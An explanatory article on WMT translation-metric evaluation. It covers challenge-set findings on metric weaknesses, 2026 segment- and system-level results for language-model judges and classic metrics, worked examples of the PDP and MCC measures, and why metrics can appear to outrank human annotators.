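Rare errors have little effect on average agreement. A metric that failed to detect any wrong pronouns could still rank systems well if few translations contained one. WMT therefore invites researchers to submit challenge sets, which are collections of examples designed to make metrics fail. Metric developers score each set without knowing the answers, and the researchers who submitted it analyse the scores. The results don't count towards the official rankings.

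In 2025, according to Lavie and colleagues, the sets exposed four main weaknesses:

- Metrics could give good scores to fluent text that had nothing to do with the source.
- They showed systematic gender bias.
- Their scores were unstable on very bad or unusual output.
- They agreed poorly with people on languages with little training data.

The first weakness is especially worrying for anyone who uses a metric to filter translations, because a hurried reader can also miss fluent nonsense. Machine Translate's *WMT26* reproduces the conference programme, which lists further tests for 2026, including one for gender bias across occupations and one for whether metrics treat omissions and additions differently.

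These challenge sets show that a failure exists, but not how often it occurs in practice. Their examples are chosen because they are expected to be difficult, so a low score on them can accompany a good result on ordinary texts.

### The 2026 results

The 2026 evaluation differed from the previous one in several ways. The human scores came from contrastive ESA, in which raters saw three translations on screen at once. WMT (2026) provided references that were either machine output corrected by people or translations generated and selected by programs. It also planned to include newer language models as baselines.

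The segment-level measure was also new. Pairwise Difference Pearson, or PDP, takes two translations of the same source and subtracts one score from the other. If people gave Translation A ("The committee did approve the plan on Monday") 20 points and Translation B 95, the human difference is −75. If a metric gave them 40 and 80, its difference is −40. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* explains that PDP pools these differences from all segments and calculates a single correlation. Giving equal scores to two nearly equal translations lowers a judge's PDP only slightly, because its difference of 0 is close to the human difference.

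*Hy-MT3*, a report by the technology company Tencent, reproduces some of the official results for eight of the 21 language pairs, including Czech into Vietnamese and English into Northern Sámi. Tencent used the same procedure to calculate the figures for its own judge, TransRubric, which checks a translation against a list of possible problems and then gives a score.

| Metric | Segments (PDP) | Systems (soft pairwise accuracy) |
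|---|---|---|
| TransRubric, with Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.744 | 0.920 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| GEMBA-poly, with Llama 3.3 | 0.510 | 0.884 |
| BERTScore | 0.496 | 0.858 |
| CometKiwi | 0.426 | 0.724 |

The best language-model judges now led at both levels, without using a reference. They were no longer weak on single segments, but this was probably due partly to the change of measure and not only to newer models. The choice of model still matters. GEMBA-poly, which used Llama 3.3, an open 70-billion-parameter model from 2024, did worse than chrF on segments. The Gemini model used in TransRubric did almost as well without TransRubric's list of problems.

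Part of the 2025 reversal lasted. chrF again ranked systems better than COMET-22 and xCOMET, though COMET-22 was slightly ahead on segments. BERTScore fell from among the leaders on segments in 2025 to near the bottom. The use of corrected machine output as references may be part of the reason, because Hanna and Bojar had found that BERTScore could score a faulty translation above a better one when the reference was a corrected version of the faulty one.

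The official findings paper is subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". If that holds across languages, companies could run a good judge on their own computers and keep the same version for as long as they liked. The planned baselines included two open model families, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6.

The new task of detecting error-free segments used a different measure. Programs could not use a reference, and failing to follow the translation instructions counted as an error. WMT (2026) chose the Matthews correlation coefficient because one label would probably be much more common than the other:

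MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of error-free segments that the program passes, and TN is the number of faulty segments that it rejects. FP is the number of faulty segments that it passes, and FN is the number of error-free segments that it rejects. Suppose 20 of 100 segments are error-free. A program that rejects everything is right 80% of the time, but its MCC counts as 0. A program that passes 12 of the 20 error-free segments and 8 faulty ones is right 84% of the time, and its MCC is (12 × 72 − 8 × 8) / 1,600, or 0.5. The organisers included a program that rejects everything as a baseline, along with Bicleaner (a tool for filtering training data) and a version of COMET that needs no reference.

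### Metrics compared with human raters

Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) compared metrics and human annotators, using one set of human annotations as the standard. The best metrics often ranked level with the other annotators or above them, but the researchers advised caution about concluding that metrics judge translations as well as people do.

One reason a metric can outrank a human annotator is that a single annotator's scores contain random errors. Suppose that two annotators' scores correlate at 0.5 because each adds such errors to the true quality. Each then correlates with the true quality at √0.5, or 0.71. A metric that correlates with the true quality at 0.75 will correlate with the first annotator at 0.75 × 0.71, or 0.53, and so outrank the second annotator. The metric is more accurate than either person alone, but less accurate than the average of their scores, which correlates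 with the true quality at 0.82.

A metric can also outrank a human annotator by making the same mistakes as the annotator whose scores serve as the standard. If that annotator overlooks the missing "not" in Translation A, a metric that also misses it will agree with the standard more closely than a second annotator who correctly notices it. Trained metrics are particularly likely to benefit, because they learn from earlier annotations made under similar instructions.

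Tencent compared TransRubric with ten annotators who had specialised in English. The annotators scored three translations of each of 217 Chinese or English texts, and translation experts then revised all the scores and averaged them to create the standard. TransRubric chose the same translation as the experts in 59.9% of pairs, compared with an average of 54.7% for the annotators. It did better than seven of the ten, while the other three reached 60.1% to 61.3%. This is a fairly strong result, since the standard was built from the annotators' own scores.

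*Hy-MT3* also presents TransRubric as far more consistent than the annotators. Its scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 3.3 points across ten runs, compared with 15.6 across the ten annotators. But this compares repeated judgments by one program with single judgments by ten different people. Consistency also doesn't show that the scores are accurate, since a program that gave every translation 50 points would be perfectly consistent.

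Human annotators can also miss poor coherence between the segments of a document. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares two versions of translated documents, DOC and MIX, to test whether ESA reflects how well the segments fit together. The human scores for the two versions were equivalent to within 3 points, and all 14 automatic metrics also scored them as equivalent. The metrics designed for whole documents showed the largest differences, but in the wrong direction. A metric that detected poor coherence would gain nothing when compared with these annotators, and might rank lower.
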